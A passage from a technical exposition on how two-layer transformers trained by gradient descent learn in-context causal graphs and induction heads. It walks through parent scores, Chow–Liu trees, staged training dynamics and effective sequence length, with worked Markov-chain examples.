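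I_χ²(s_i; s_j | π) ≤ α^(d−1) I_χ²(s_i; s_p(i) | π).

Every competitor other than i itself is at least two arrows away, so for each kernel the parent leads by at least (1 − α)/2 times its own score.

Two conditions keep this lead above zero. First, every transition probability must exceed γ/S for some fixed γ > 0. Any two rows of π then overlap by at least γ, so α ≤ 1 − γ. Second, the chain must not reach its stationary distribution μ in a single step. Nichani and colleagues require the squared distances from each row of π to μ to add up to at least γ²/S, which gives a parent score of at least γ²/S. Together, the two bounds guarantee a lead of at least γ³/(2S).

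One step of that derivation needs correcting. The condition weights all rows equally, but the information weights each row by how often its value occurs. If the only unusual row belongs to a rare value, the condition can hold even though the information is smaller than claimed. For example, suppose a is followed by a with probability 0.94, b is followed by a with probability 0.88, and γ = 0.1. The squared distances add up to 0.0063, which is above the required 0.005, but the χ²-information is only 0.0036. Every value has a stationary probability of at least γ/S, so the information is at least γ³/S² and the guaranteed lead becomes γ⁴/(2S²). The ranking still holds, and so does the main theorem, because its constants may depend on any fixed power of 1/γ and S. When μ is uniform, the published figure is correct.

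### Attention to the position itself

The argument so far doesn't cover j = i, because a token doesn't depend on itself through its parent. The bound on the score doesn't settle this case either, because in the two-state example it would be (0.64 + 1)/2 = 0.82, which is above the parent's score.

Nichani and colleagues calculate this case directly. The pair (s_i, s_i) can only take equal values, so for a given kernel its score is

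Σ_s π(s | s) − 1.

The score is positive for kernels that tend to repeat the current value and negative for kernels that tend to leave it. These scores cancel on average under a further condition, the constant mean, which requires every transition probability to average 1/S over the prior. The S repetition probabilities then add up to 1 on average, so the average score is zero.

The fourth condition on the prior is permutation symmetry, meaning that relabelling the values leaves the prior unchanged. The ranking of the scores does not depend on this condition.

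### Siblings, grandparents and children

The data processing inequality ranks a token's parent above its siblings, even when a sibling resembles the token more than the parent does. This can happen if, for instance, a kernel sends each value to a different one, so that siblings usually match each other and never match their parent. The parent still ranks first because the score depends on how well one value predicts the other, whether or not they are equal.

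The scores obey a more exact rule: an earlier sibling always has the same score as the grandparent. For the grandparent, let x be its value, s the value of the parent and s′ the value of the child. For the sibling, let x be the value of the shared parent, s the value of the sibling and s′ the value of the child at i. In both cases the score is

E_π[ Σ_{x,s,s′} μ(x) π(s | x) π(s′ | s) π(s′ | x) / μ(s′) ] − 1.

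The grandparent and sibling cases differ only in where the factors come from. For the grandparent, π(s′ | s) describes an arrow of the graph and π(s′ | x) comes from the query and its answer. For the sibling, these sources are swapped. Both therefore score zero in the repeating-or-alternating example.

Children of i come after it, so the causal mask excludes them. A search by mutual information would need this exclusion, because a token shares exactly as much information with its child as with its parent. Whether the score needs it depends on the kernel. Without the mask, a child's score would be the average of Σ π(s′ | s) π(s | s′) − 1. When tokens can take only two values, this always equals the parent's score, so attention would be split between the parent and the children. For the kernel that runs in a circle, the child would score −0.81 and the parent 1.62, because the score depends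 on the direction in which the circle turns.

### How far the guarantee falls short of the actual lead

In the repeating-or-alternating chain, every transition probability is 0.9 or 0.1, so γ is 0.2 (strictly, any value just below it). With S = 2, the guaranteed lead is 0.2³/4 = 0.002. The parent's actual lead over the great-grandparent is 0.64 − 0.41 = 0.23, more than a hundred times as large.

Most of the difference comes from using γ in place of the kernel's actual properties. The condition on mixing guarantees a parent score of only 0.02, whereas the actual score is 0.64. Using 0.64 and α = 0.8 in the bound for a given kernel raises the guaranteed lead to 0.064.

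A sharper inequality doubles the lower bound on the lead again. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) equates the contraction coefficient of the chi-square divergence with the square of the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a covariance by the geometric mean of the variances, which is never more than the arithmetic mean used above. If σ is the maximal correlation between parent and child, these two facts give a lead of at least (1 − σ) times the parent's score. Here σ = 0.8, so the lead is at least 0.128.

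For a single kernel, this can't be improved in general, since at λ = 0.8 the parent's score exceeds the grandparent's by exactly 0.64 − 0.512 = 0.128. The rest of the actual lead comes from averaging over kernels, which cancels the grandparent's score and leaves the great-grandparent with the next highest score. Cheng and colleagues call the difference between the highest value and the next highest the information gap, which sets the speed of learning, as shown below.

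### The oracle algorithm and Chow–Liu trees

The ranking by mutual information suggests a simple way to find the graph without a neural network. Nichani and colleagues present it as an oracle algorithm, meaning that it takes the exact mutual informations as given. For each position i before the last:

1. Compute I_f(s_i; s_j | π) for every earlier position j.
2. If all of these are zero, declare i a root.
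3. Otherwise, make the position with the largest value the parent of i.

This is a special case of the method in Chow and Liu's 1968 paper, *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, which approximates the joint distribution of n variables by a product in which each variable depends on at most one other. Chow and Liu measured the error by the approximation's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For a given tree, this divergence equals a constant minus the sum of the mutual informations along the branches, so the best tree is the one with the largest sum. There are n^(n−2) possible trees, too many to try one by one, but a greedy procedure finds the best. It goes through the pairs of variables from the highest mutual information to the lowest and connects each pair unless that would close a loop.

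Chow and Liu tested the method on about 19,000 hand-printed digits, each described by 96 yes-or-no measurements. A classifier that treated the measurements as independent misread 0.901 percent of the test digits. Making each measurement depend on the one before it reduced the error to 0.829 percent. The best trees reduced it to 0.417 percent, so most of the improvement came from choosing which measurements depended on which.

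The Chow–Liu procedure does not assume that the order of the variables is known, and mutual information is symmetric, so the connections it finds have no direction. The oracle algorithm is given the order, so it can choose the best earlier partner for each position separately. No loop can arise because each position makes only one connection backwards. The result is still the forest with the largest total mutual information. If two positions have no arrow between them, the data processing inequality implies that their mutual information is no larger than that of any arrow on the path between them, so replacing one of those arrows with a direct connection never increases the total.

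Neither procedure works directly on the training data. Chow and Liu estimate mutual information from many samples of one distribution, but here each sequence has its own kernel and contains only one token per position. Pooling the sequences gives the wrong dependences. Gradient descent avoids this problem by using each sequence's query and answer.

Nichani and colleagues write that the gradient dynamics mimic the oracle algorithm. Under their conditions, both select the same parent, but the two differ at the other positions, and that difference matters when a condition fails.

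Cheng and colleagues designed a family of measures, one for each function f, for training attention heads to find several parents. With a single parent and f(z) = z² − z, their measure is the same as the parent score g. They point out that they cannot guarantee that the parent maximises the measure for a general f. For this f and a single parent, that guarantee follows from the argument of Nichani and colleagues.

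### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Variants of the two-state chain show what each condition contributes. For any kernel with two values, a position d arrows away has the score λ^(d+1), where λ is again the second eigenvalue, and the position itself has the score λ. Averaging over the prior gives:

| Prior | Condition dropped | Itself | Parent | Grandparent or sibling | Great-grandparent |
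|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8 or −0.8, equally likely | None | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |
| λ = 1 or −1, equally likely | Lower bound on transitions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| λ = 0 | No mixing in one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 or −0.5, with unequal values | Permutation symmetry | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0.8 | Constant mean | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

**The lower bound on transitions.** With λ = 1 every token repeats its parent, and with λ = −1 every token differs from it. In both cases no step loses information, and the parent ties with the great-grandparent. (These kernels also violate the basic requirements, since the first is reducible and the second is periodic.) The parent and the great-grandparent have the same value in every sequence, so moving the arrow from one to the other would leave the data unchanged, and no method, including gradient descent, could tell the two graphs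 apart. The network also predicts equally well whichever of them it attends to. Chow and Liu found the same kind of ambiguity in a four-variable example, where three equal branch weights led to three equally good trees.

Near this extreme the lead is small but positive. At λ = ±0.99 it is 0.02.

The lower bound is sufficient but not necessary. A kernel can contain zeros and still have α < 1, as long as any two rows share at least one possible outcome. Some graphs do not need even this shared outcome. One example is the graph of input-output pairs, with inputs drawn uniformly and a random permutation as the kernel, so that each input has exactly one output. Most transition probabilities are zero, but each tree has only two positions, so there is no grandparent or sibling whose score could match the parent's. The parent scores S − 1, and every other position scores zero. This includes i itself,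 because a random permutation leaves one value in place on average.

The experiments of Nichani and colleagues also do not strictly meet this condition, because their Dirichlet distribution can produce probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the theorem requires a fixed γ for every kernel. They remark that a draw meets the requirements with probability 0.99 for a suitable γ, if the distribution's parameter is held constant. The remaining draws can reduce the parent's average lead but cannot reverse the ranking, because even without the lower bound, the data processing inequality prevents any other earlier position from scoring higher than the parent under any kernel.

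**No mixing in one step.** If λ = 0, each token is independent of its parent, so all scores are zero and the graph has no effect on the data. If λ takes either sign with equal probability, the parent leads by λ² − λ⁴. This lead is zero when there is no dependence (λ = 0) or perfect dependence (|λ| = 1), and it peaks at 0.25 when |λ| is about 0.71. At λ = ±0.1 it is only 0.0099, which a small error in the gradient could hide.

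The parent can get the largest score even without permutation symmetry. Suppose that value a repeats with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.6 in half of the sequences, and with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 in the other half. This prior is not symmetric, because swapping the names of the values would change it, but every transition probability still averages one half and the parent's score is clearly the largest. Nichani and colleagues need the symmetry only for the second layer, where it ensures that training treats all values alike and changes A⁽²⁾ along a single direction.

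**The constant mean.** If λ is always 0.8, the kernel violates this condition but satisfies the other three. The position itself then scores 0.80 and the parent 0.64. At position 4 of the chain, the first gradient step raises the entry for the position itself by four times as much as the entry for the parent. As attention moves towards the position itself, the average score in the row rises above 0.64. From then on the parent's entry shrinks too, so the first layer ends up encoding no graph.

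Yet the network still does well on its training objective. When the kernel never changes, the network has nothing to learn from the context, and "the answer is probably the same as the query" is a good rule. If every position attends to itself, the second layer gives extra weight to copies of the last token. In a long sequence with equal numbers of both values, setting exp(β₂) = 9 gives the last token's value a probability of exactly 0.9, which is the best possible forecast. The constant mean removes such shortcuts because it makes the last token alone uninformative about the answer on average.

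The parent still gets the largest score under a moderate imbalance. If λ = 0.8 in a share q of the sequences and −0.8 in the rest, the position itself scores 0.8(2q − 1), which exceeds the parent's 0.64 only when q is above 0.9. In general, with two values, the mean of λ must be smaller than the mean of λ². A bias towards alternation is harmless because it lowers the position's own score. Another remedy is to forbid attention to the position itself, as Cheng and colleagues do in their attention layer. With one parent, the ranking of the remaining positions then holds for any mean of λ. Their experiments use graphs with two parents and a single fixed kernel.

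**The shared kernel.** The same kernel must also govern every arrow and the final query, a premise left off the list because it is part of the task. Without it, the dependence between a token and its parent need not resemble the dependence between query and answer. Suppose λ = 0.8 for the query, but −0.8 for the arrow into i and for the arrow into its parent. The parent still has the most information about the token, 0.64 against the grandparent's 0.41. But its score is 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.64, while the grandparent's is 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51. The oracle algorithm would therefore find the parent, while gradient descent would move towards the grandparent.

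### When the parent is missing from the sequence

The proof also assumes that the network's input includes every position in the graph. If the parent of i still influences the token at i but is missing from the sequence, no visible position separates i from its other relatives, and the data processing inequality no longer determines which position gets the largest score.

In the repeating-or-alternating chain, the grandparent is the most informative position left, with a χ²-information of 0.41, but its score is zero, so the gradient favours the great-grandparent. A network that attended to the great-grandparent everywhere would count transitions over three arrows instead of one, and so would give the likelier value a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.9. If only a few parents are missing, the counts over three arrows mix with correct ones from the rest of the sequence.

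If the missing parent is a root with two visible children, the later child has only its sibling to attend to. The sibling's score is zero under this prior, so gradient descent leaves the later child's attention spread evenly, as it would for a root, even though the siblings are dependent.

The Chow–Liu procedure would connect them. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010) analyses the procedure on trees with hidden nodes. For symmetric discrete distributions, mutual information decreases with a measure of distance in the tree, so the procedure joins the visible nodes into the tree with the shortest total distance. In the two-state chain, this distance is proportional to the number of arrows. Chow–Liu therefore connects a token to its nearest visible relatives, whereas the gradient gives larger scores to relatives whose dependence resembles a single arrow, even if they are further away.

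A parent's value can also be visible but sometimes wrong. *Optimal Rates for Learning Hidden Tree Structures* (2019) applies the Chow–Liu algorithm to trees whose nodes can be observed only through noise. In the two-state chain, suppose the sequence shows the wrong value for the parent with probability ε and the correct value for every other position. The parent's information becomes 0.64(1 − 2ε)², which falls below the grandparent's 0.41 once ε exceeds 0.10. Its score becomes 0.64(1 − 2ε), which stays above the great-grandparent's 0.41 until ε reaches 0.18. At an error rate of 15 percent, a search by mutual information would choose the grandparent, while the gradient would still favour the parent.

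## From a gradient to a learned graph

The first gradient step ranks the candidates for each position's parent but leaves attention nearly uniform. To turn this ranking into a learned graph, Nichani and colleagues train the reduced model in two stages, starting from A⁽¹⁾ = 0 and A⁽²⁾ = β₀ times the identity. In stage one, they train only A⁽¹⁾ by gradient descent, for τ₁ steps with learning rate η₁, the factor that multiplies the gradient at each step. In stage two, they hold A⁽¹⁾ fixed and train A⁽²⁾ the same way, for τ₂ steps with learning rate η₂.

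### Stage one: the parent's lead grows

Take one row i whose position has a parent. Write w_j for the attention weight on position j, g_j for its score, ḡ for the attention-weighted average score, and use the index p for the parent. The parent's lead over j is the difference between their entries in A⁽¹⁾. In one step it grows by

(η₁β₀/(ST)) · [ (w_p − w_j)(g_p − ḡ) + w_j(g_p − g_j) ],

apart from errors of order 1/√T_eff in the scores. In the first step all weights are equal, so the first term in the brackets is zero, and the second is positive because the parent has the highest score. From then on the parent also has the largest weight and both terms are positive. The lead therefore keeps growing until training stops.

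If δ is the information gap between the parent's score and the next highest, the expression in brackets is at least w_p(1 − w_p)δ. Halving the gap at most doubles the number of steps needed under this bound. The factor w_p(1 − w_p) comes from the Jacobian of the softmax. It slows learning when the parent has little weight, because changing its entry then has little effect on the output, and again when the parent has nearly all the weight, because there is little left to gain.

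Position 4 of the repeating-or-alternating chain shows both effects. Its parent has a score of 0.64, the great-grandparent 0.41, and the other two candidates zero. Following the update in small steps, and ignoring the error terms, gives these attention weights:

| Time, in units of ST/(η₁β₀) steps | Parent | Great-grandparent | Grandparent | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
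| 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| about 200 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The great-grandparent's entry grows at first because its score, 0.41, is above the row's average. As attention moves to the parent, the average rises past that score and the great-grandparent's entry starts to shrink. The parent's entry takes about nine times as long to go from 0.80 to 0.99 as it does to reach 0.80.

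### How many steps stage one takes

Nichani and colleagues bound the time by treating the two ends separately. Early on, the parent's weight may be as low as 1/T, so the lead grows by at least a constant times η₁β₀/T² per step. A lead of log(2T) is enough to give the parent more than half of the attention, and it takes at most about T² log T/(η₁β₀) steps to build up. After that, the weight still missing from the parent is the bottleneck. Until it has fallen to 1/T, the lead again grows by at least a constant times η₁β₀/T² per step. The total is therefore also of order

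τ₁ ≈ T² log T/(η₁β₀),

with a constant that depends on γ and S. At that point every position with a parent gives it a weight of 1 − O(1/T).

The pair graph allows a more exact answer, because all of a position's candidates except the parent have a score of zero. If the steps are small and i is large, raising the parent's weight to 1 − α takes about

(ST/(η₁β₀g_p)) · ( i + 1/α + 2 log(i/α) )

steps. The term i is the cost of starting from a weight of 1/i, so later positions learn more slowly. The term 1/α is the cost of finishing. For positions near the end of the sequence and α = 1/T, the two are about equal, and the total is close to 2ST²/(η₁β₀g_p). The factor log T in the published bound is thus unnecessary here. It appears because the proof applies the slowest growth rate of each phase to the whole phase.

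β₀ is at most of order T_eff^(−3/2), or about one millionth for a chain with T = 10,000. It multiplies the whole gradient in stage one, so a larger learning rate can make up for a smaller β₀ and keep the step count down. The proof constrains only the product η₁τ₁β₀, so even a single step is enough if η₁ is of order T² log T/β₀. A single step needs the log T factor because the growth can speed up only over several steps.

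Learning the whole graph hardly changes the loss. With the values above, the loss on the repeating-or-alternating chain falls by about 3 × 10⁻⁷ from its initial 0.69, whereas it would be 0.33 if the kernel were known. Nearly all of the improvement comes in stage two, so in this procedure the loss curve gives almost no sign that the first layer has learned the graph.

### Roots during stage one

All scores in a root's row are zero, so only the approximation errors move its entries. After τ₁ steps, according to Nichani and colleagues, each of its weights is within a constant times

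T log T/(√T_eff · i²)

of the uniform value 1/i. This is a tight bound for late roots and an empty one for early roots. On the pair graph, where T_eff = T, the permitted deviation is smaller than 1/i only if i exceeds about √T log T. With T = 10,000 and the constant set to 1, this leaves out the first 900 or so positions. Early roots may therefore drift towards some arbitrary earlier position. They make up a shrinking share of a longer sequence, and the proof counts their effect on the prediction as an error.

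### Stage two: the second layer sharpens

Because of the prior's permutation symmetry, the diagonal entries of A⁽²⁾ all share one value and the off-diagonal entries all share another. Only the difference between these values, β₂, affects the attention, because adding a constant to every entry of A⁽²⁾ would raise the scores of all T positions equally and leave the softmax unchanged.

Let z_i again be the attention that position i gives to copies of the last token. After stage one, z_i is close to 1 if the parent of i matches the last token and close to 0 otherwise. The gradient raises β₂ in proportion to the average of z over the positions that hold the answer minus its average over all positions, with both averages weighted by the second layer's current attention. So β₂ grows as long as the positions that hold the answer have a parent that matches the last token more often than positions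 in general do.

Nichani and colleagues show that as the sequence gets longer, this difference approaches a weighted sum of f-divergences between the rows of the kernel and μ. The functions f are convex and depend on β₂ and the share of roots. The difference is therefore positive, with a lower bound proportional to exp(−2β₂).

The exponential slowdown appears in the repeating-or-alternating chain. With a perfect first layer and an infinitely long sequence, the difference falls from 0.32 at β₂ = 0 to 0.034 when exp(β₂) = 10 and 0.0006 when exp(β₂) = 100. As a result, β₂ grows like half the logarithm of the number of steps. With η₂ = 1, exp(β₂) reaches 79 after about 550 steps, and the network then gives the more likely value a probability of 0.89 instead of the correct 0.90.

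The proof stops much earlier, when exp(β₂) is of order T_eff^(1/12)/log^(1/6) T. Reaching that point takes about T_eff^(1/6)/η₂ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The error from replacing counts in a finite sequence by their expected values grows like exp(β₂) · log^(1/2) T/T_eff^(1/4), while the guaranteed signal shrinks like exp(−2β₂). Once the error is as large as the signal, the proof no longer establishes the sign of the gradient.

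The final β₂ is thus of order log T_eff, but with a coefficient of only 1/12. If the chain had a million tokens and the unspecified constant were 1, a matching position would get only about twice the weight of a non-matching one, and the more likely value would have a predicted probability of 0.64.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 combines the stages. It assumes the four conditions on the prior, an effective length of at least some fixed polynomial in 1/γ and S, and a share of at least γ of positions that have a parent. There are then learning rates, step counts and a value for the small constant in the loss such that the trained model θ̂ satisfies

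L(θ̂) − L* ≤ C · log T/T_eff^(cγ), and w(i, p(i)) ≥ 1 − C/T for every i with a parent.

L is the population loss, including the small constant inside the logarithm. L* is the lowest loss any forecaster could reach, even one that knew the kernel, and it equals the average entropy, or unpredictability, of the kernel's rows. c is a fixed positive constant, and C depends polynomially on 1/γ and S. The first inequality implies that the predictions approach the best possible ones as the effective length grows. The second implies that the network makes these predictions by attending to parents.

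The inequality for attention is much stronger than the one for the loss. In the last line of their proof, Nichani and colleagues obtain an exponent cγ of γ/24. Since γ cannot exceed 1, the bound on the excess loss shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the 24th root of the sequence length. In the repeating-or-alternating chain, where γ = 0.2, the exponent is 1/120. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound would take a sequence about 10³⁶ times as long. The theorem therefore shows that the excess loss vanishes in the limit, but it is not useful in practice for estimating the loss at a given length. Much of the bound's weakness comes from the early stop in stage two.

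Theorem 2 covers kernels that the prior never produces. Let π̃ be any kernel whose transition probabilities are all at least γ/S, and suppose a sequence is generated from it on the same graph. With probability at least 0.99 over that sequence, every predicted probability is within C · log T/T_eff^(cγ) of the true π̃(s′ | s_T). For example, a network trained only on symmetric kernels with λ = 0.8 or −0.8 would also predict accurately, given a long enough sequence, when a follows a with probability 0.9 and follows b with probability 0.3.

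This works because the trained network counts transitions, which doesn't require knowing the prior. Symmetry and the constant mean matter only during training. After that, the proof requires only that every transition occur often enough for the counts to settle, which the lower bound of γ/S ensures. The graph must stay the same, however, because it is stored in A⁽¹⁾.

### What the proof fixes in advance

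Both theorems apply to gradient descent on the population loss, which has no sampling error, and to the reduced model, where all but two blocks of weights stay at the values the solution needs. In particular, the output matrix already reads from the correct compartment when training begins. The proof also separates the stages and gives the second layer a small preference for matching values.

The last of these seems the least natural, since it supplies part of the answer in advance. The first-order formula for the loss suggests that the reduced model could learn that part on its own. If β₂ starts at zero and first-layer attention is uniform, the loss falls with β₂ at a rate of 1/(ST) times the sum of the rows' average scores. On the pair graph, the average is g_p/i for a position with a parent and zero for a root, so the sum is positive and β₂ begins to rise. Edelman and colleagues found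 that the first step in their chain model goes in the same direction.

But the signal is weak, about log T/T times as strong as after stage one. At T = 10,000 that is roughly a thousandth, whereas the proof allows errors of order 1/√T, or a hundredth, so it cannot establish that β₂ moves in the right direction from zero. Starting from a positive β₀ avoids the problem.

### An earlier account in three gradient steps

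The idea that the upper parts of the circuit are learned first predates the theorem. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues studied sequences of characters that mostly followed fixed character-pair frequencies from Shakespeare's text. Within each sequence, however, each of a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, which changed from one sequence to the next. Predicting these successors requires an induction head. They left the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and trained each layer's attention matrix and the second layer's output matrix, which turns an attended token into a prediction.

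They then froze some of these matrices for the first 300 training steps. Training the attention matrices achieved nothing until the output matrix had learned to map tokens to themselves. The output matrix could learn this on its own, while attention was still uniform. The second layer's attention was also easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the first layer's was with the second frozen, although training both together seemed to help.

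To explain the order, Bietti and colleagues calculated three single steps on the population loss for a simplified version with one trigger and uniform distributions:

1. The first step changes the output matrix. The correct answer is certain to have appeared earlier in the sequence, while other tokens are not, so the gradient associates seeing a token with predicting it.
2. The second step changes the second layer's attention. The first layer still averages everything up to each position. Just after its first occurrence, the trigger makes up a larger share of this average than at a typical position, so the gradient learns to match the query with that average.
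3. The third step changes the first layer's attention. With copying and matching in place, the gradient favours attention from each position to the one before it.

In both accounts, the first layer learns from a second layer that already slightly favors matches. This is true even though Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second, because their output matrix starts in its final form and β₀ takes the place of the second layer's first step.

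The three-step calculation is a heuristic argument. In its bounds for the second step, the signal is of order 1/T and the error is of order T/N, where N is the vocabulary size, so the vocabulary must be much larger than T². The experiments used 65 characters and sequences of length 256, far outside that range, and the circuit still formed. The calculation also covers only the chain and does not bound the final loss. Theorem 1 assumes the opposite regime, where the sequence length is much larger than the vocabulary size. It bounds the loss after many training steps for any graph with at most one parent per position.

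In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, the first layer learned to attend to the previous token much faster at early positions than at late ones, which fits both accounts. They attribute this to the triggers, which usually first appear early in a sequence. Under the formula for the pair graph, early positions also tend to learn faster, even without triggers, because later positions start with their attention spread over more candidates.

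### Does training need the stages?

In a closely related task, the stages probably arise without being imposed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a two-layer disentangled transformer that sees pairs of items and labels and must recall the label of one item. All weights start at zero and train together on the population loss. If the data have no preferred direction, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the model is. In the experiments, only three of the 19 coordinates became large: one for attending from a label to its item, one for matching the query and one for output. Training these three alone produced almost the same curves. The paper proves, only for this three-parameter version, that the parameters emerge in a fixed order, in a time that grows with the square of the context length.

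*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a result similar to Theorem 1, but only for chains and for a simplified version of a different two-layer architecture. This suggests the argument does not depend on the details of the disentangled transformer.

Stage-wise training can also give a different result from joint training. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) compares the two on a recognition task in which a network with four heads must attend to two target symbols. Under joint training, two heads reliably learned to attend to one symbol each. When the layers were trained in three phases, one head attended to its symbol nearly as well, but in many runs the second symbol received little more attention than irrelevant ones. This failure has no direct counterpart here, because a single head is enough when each token has one parent. With several parents, however, a stage-wise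 proof might not describe ordinary training.

### Training all blocks together

Nichani and colleagues tested the simplifications directly by removing them. They trained full two-layer disentangled transformers, with one head per layer and every block trainable, on a chain, the pair graph and a random graph. They used S = 10 and T = 20 and drew the rows of each kernel from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. These rows are far from uniform, since two draws from the same row agree 55 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for a uniform row. Training ran for 131,072 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. The initial learning rate was 1 according to the main text but 0.3 according to the appendix.

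In these runs, both attention matrices and the output matrix started at zero, without the planted β₀ or the ready-made output matrix. The first step can then change only the output matrix, because the attention matrices affect the loss only through it. The signal about parents cannot reach the first layer until the second layer's attention matrix has moved away from zero. Learning therefore has to start at the output matrix and work down to the first layer, as Bietti and colleagues describe.

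On all three graphs, the trained weights had the pattern assumed in the reduced model. The position-by-position block of the first layer matched the table of parents. The two active blocks above it approached multiples of the identity, and all other entries stayed small. Training therefore reaches this solution even without the simplifications, at least at this size.

Nichani and colleagues generated 20 random graphs with T = 20 and S = 3. Each position was a root with probability one half and otherwise had a parent chosen uniformly from the earlier positions. After training, the average attention weight from a position to its parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across the graphs, compared with about 0.14 under uniform attention. The average was high throughout the sequence, including at late positions with many candidate parents. Because these are averages, the parent may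 not have had the largest weight in every row.

The missing 0.16 has at least two plausible causes. Each sequence contains only about nine arrows for estimating three rows of the kernel, so the approximations behind the parent score are rough. Also, in stage one of the theory, the last part of the attention takes by far the longest to move, so a run with a fixed number of steps and a falling learning rate may end before that part moves.

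## How much data recovery needs

"Sample" can mean one token within a sequence or one whole training sequence. The tokens within a sequence reveal its kernel, and the training sequences together reveal the graph. Theorem 1 sets a condition on the length of the sequences but none on their number. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for transformers in general. Classical sample complexity counts training examples, whereas the paper's "token sample complexity" is the rate at which attention with fixed weights approaches its limiting output as a single input grows longer.

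### Counting the independent tokens in a sequence

The length condition applies to the effective sequence length T_eff, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves in any tree of the graph. Nichani and colleagues describe T_eff as a rough count of the independent samples in a sequence. This count matters because the proof replaces the frequencies μ̂ with the stationary distribution μ, and μ̂ approaches μ more slowly when tokens resemble each other.

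In a two-state chain, tokens d arrows apart have correlation λ^d, where λ is again the kernel's second eigenvalue. The proof works with a finer measure built from such correlations:

T_eff(λ) = T² / Σ_{i,j} λ^{d(i,j)}.

λ is the absolute value of the correlation, and d(i, j) is infinite for positions in different trees, so those pairs add nothing to the sum. For a two-state kernel that favours repetition, T_eff(λ) is exactly the number of independent tokens whose frequencies would fluctuate as much as μ̂ does. For one that favours alternation, T_eff(λ) underestimates this number. In a long chain, the frequencies fluctuate as much as those of T/9 independent tokens when the correlation is 0.8, but only as much as those of 9T when it is −0.8.

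The number of leaves bounds the sum. The path from a position i to any position exactly d arrows away can be extended to a leaf, and different positions at that distance lead to different leaves. A tree with L leaves therefore has at most L positions at each distance from i, and adding up the powers of λ gives T_eff(λ) ≥ (1 − λ)T_eff.

This argument leaves out the paths that run upwards and end at the root. In a chain, a middle position has two others at each distance, but the chain has only one leaf. The exact value for a long chain is T(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which is below the claimed bound of T(1 − λ). Counting the root as one more possible end repairs the bound and weakens it by a factor of at most 2, which changes nothing important. In their version for graphs with several parents, Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by using the largest number of positions at any one distance, which is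 2 for a chain.

The following values are for graphs with 1,023 positions, leaving out the query:

| Graph | Most leaves in one tree | T_eff | T_eff(λ) at λ = 0.5 | T_eff(λ) at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output pairs | 1 | 1,023 | 682 | 569 |
| Chain | 1 | 1,023 | 341 | 114 |
| Complete binary tree | 512 | 2.0 | 231 | 16 |
| Star (one root, all others its children) | 1,022 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

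### Why a star defeats the gradient

In a star, every token except the root is drawn from the same row of the kernel, π(· | s_1). A sequence of any length therefore contains no information about the other rows, so no forecaster can answer a query about them from the sequence alone.

The star also removes the signal that would teach the first layer the graph. As the sequence grows, the frequencies μ̂ approach the row π(· | s_1) and not μ. Putting this row into the formula for ĝ, the score before the replacement of μ̂ by μ, gives

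Σ_{s′} π(s′ | s_1) · π(s′ | s_1)/π(s′ | s_1) − 1 = 0

for the parent, whereas the parent score g would still be 0.64 in the repeating-or-alternating example. The siblings and the position itself also average zero. The reason is visible in the circuit: if every position attends to the root, they all append the same token, and the second layer has no basis for preferring one position over another.

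The training data still contain the graph. A procedure that was given μ and computed g directly would find the root, because it would compare the tokens with μ rather than with the sequence's own frequencies. The need for a large T_eff on the star therefore reflects a real limit of this network.

Many small stars do not cause this problem. If 10,000 positions form 100 stars with 99 leaves each, T_eff is about 101, or roughly one independent observation per star.

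### Why a binary tree is easier than its leaf count suggests

About half the positions in a complete binary tree are leaves, so T_eff stays near 2 at any size and the theorem never applies. The table shows that this is pessimistic, since at λ = 0.5 the tree with 1,023 positions is equivalent to 231 independent tokens.

Depth h has 2^h positions, each with correlation λ^h to the root, so the root's value shifts the token counts at that depth by an amount of order (2λ)^h. If the tokens were independent, these counts would fluctuate by about 2^(h/2). The shift outgrows these fluctuations only if 2λ² > 1, which means λ must be above about 0.71.

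Summing over all pairs of positions gives the same dividing line:

- If 2λ² < 1, T_eff(λ) is proportional to T. At λ = 0.5 it approaches T/4.5.
- If 2λ² = 1, it grows like T/log T.
- If 2λ² > 1, it grows like T raised to the power 2 log₂(1/λ), which is about T^0.64 at λ = 0.8.

Probabilists call this line the Kesten–Stigum threshold. For a symmetric two-state kernel on a binary tree, it is also the threshold above which the leaves carry information about a distant root. Below the threshold, the influence of early positions fades and the frequencies converge almost as fast as in a chain. Above it, a few early draws influence the whole sequence, but μ̂ still approaches μ as the tree grows.

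The proof's lemmas on frequencies and transition counts already use T_eff(λ), with the cautious value λ = 1 − γ/S, before converting it to a count of leaves. These lemmas would let a theorem stated in terms of T_eff(λ) cover binary trees. But with four or more values, 1 − γ/S is always above the threshold, so the guaranteed growth would be slow even for kernels that mix quickly.

### How long a sequence must be

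Theorem 1 does not spell out the polynomial in S and 1/γ that T_eff must reach, but stage one of the proof reveals part of it. Replacing the true gradient by the parent scores introduces an error of up to C/√T_eff, and the proof needs this to be at most half of the guaranteed lead γ³/(2S). That gives

T_eff ≥ 16 C² S²/γ⁶,

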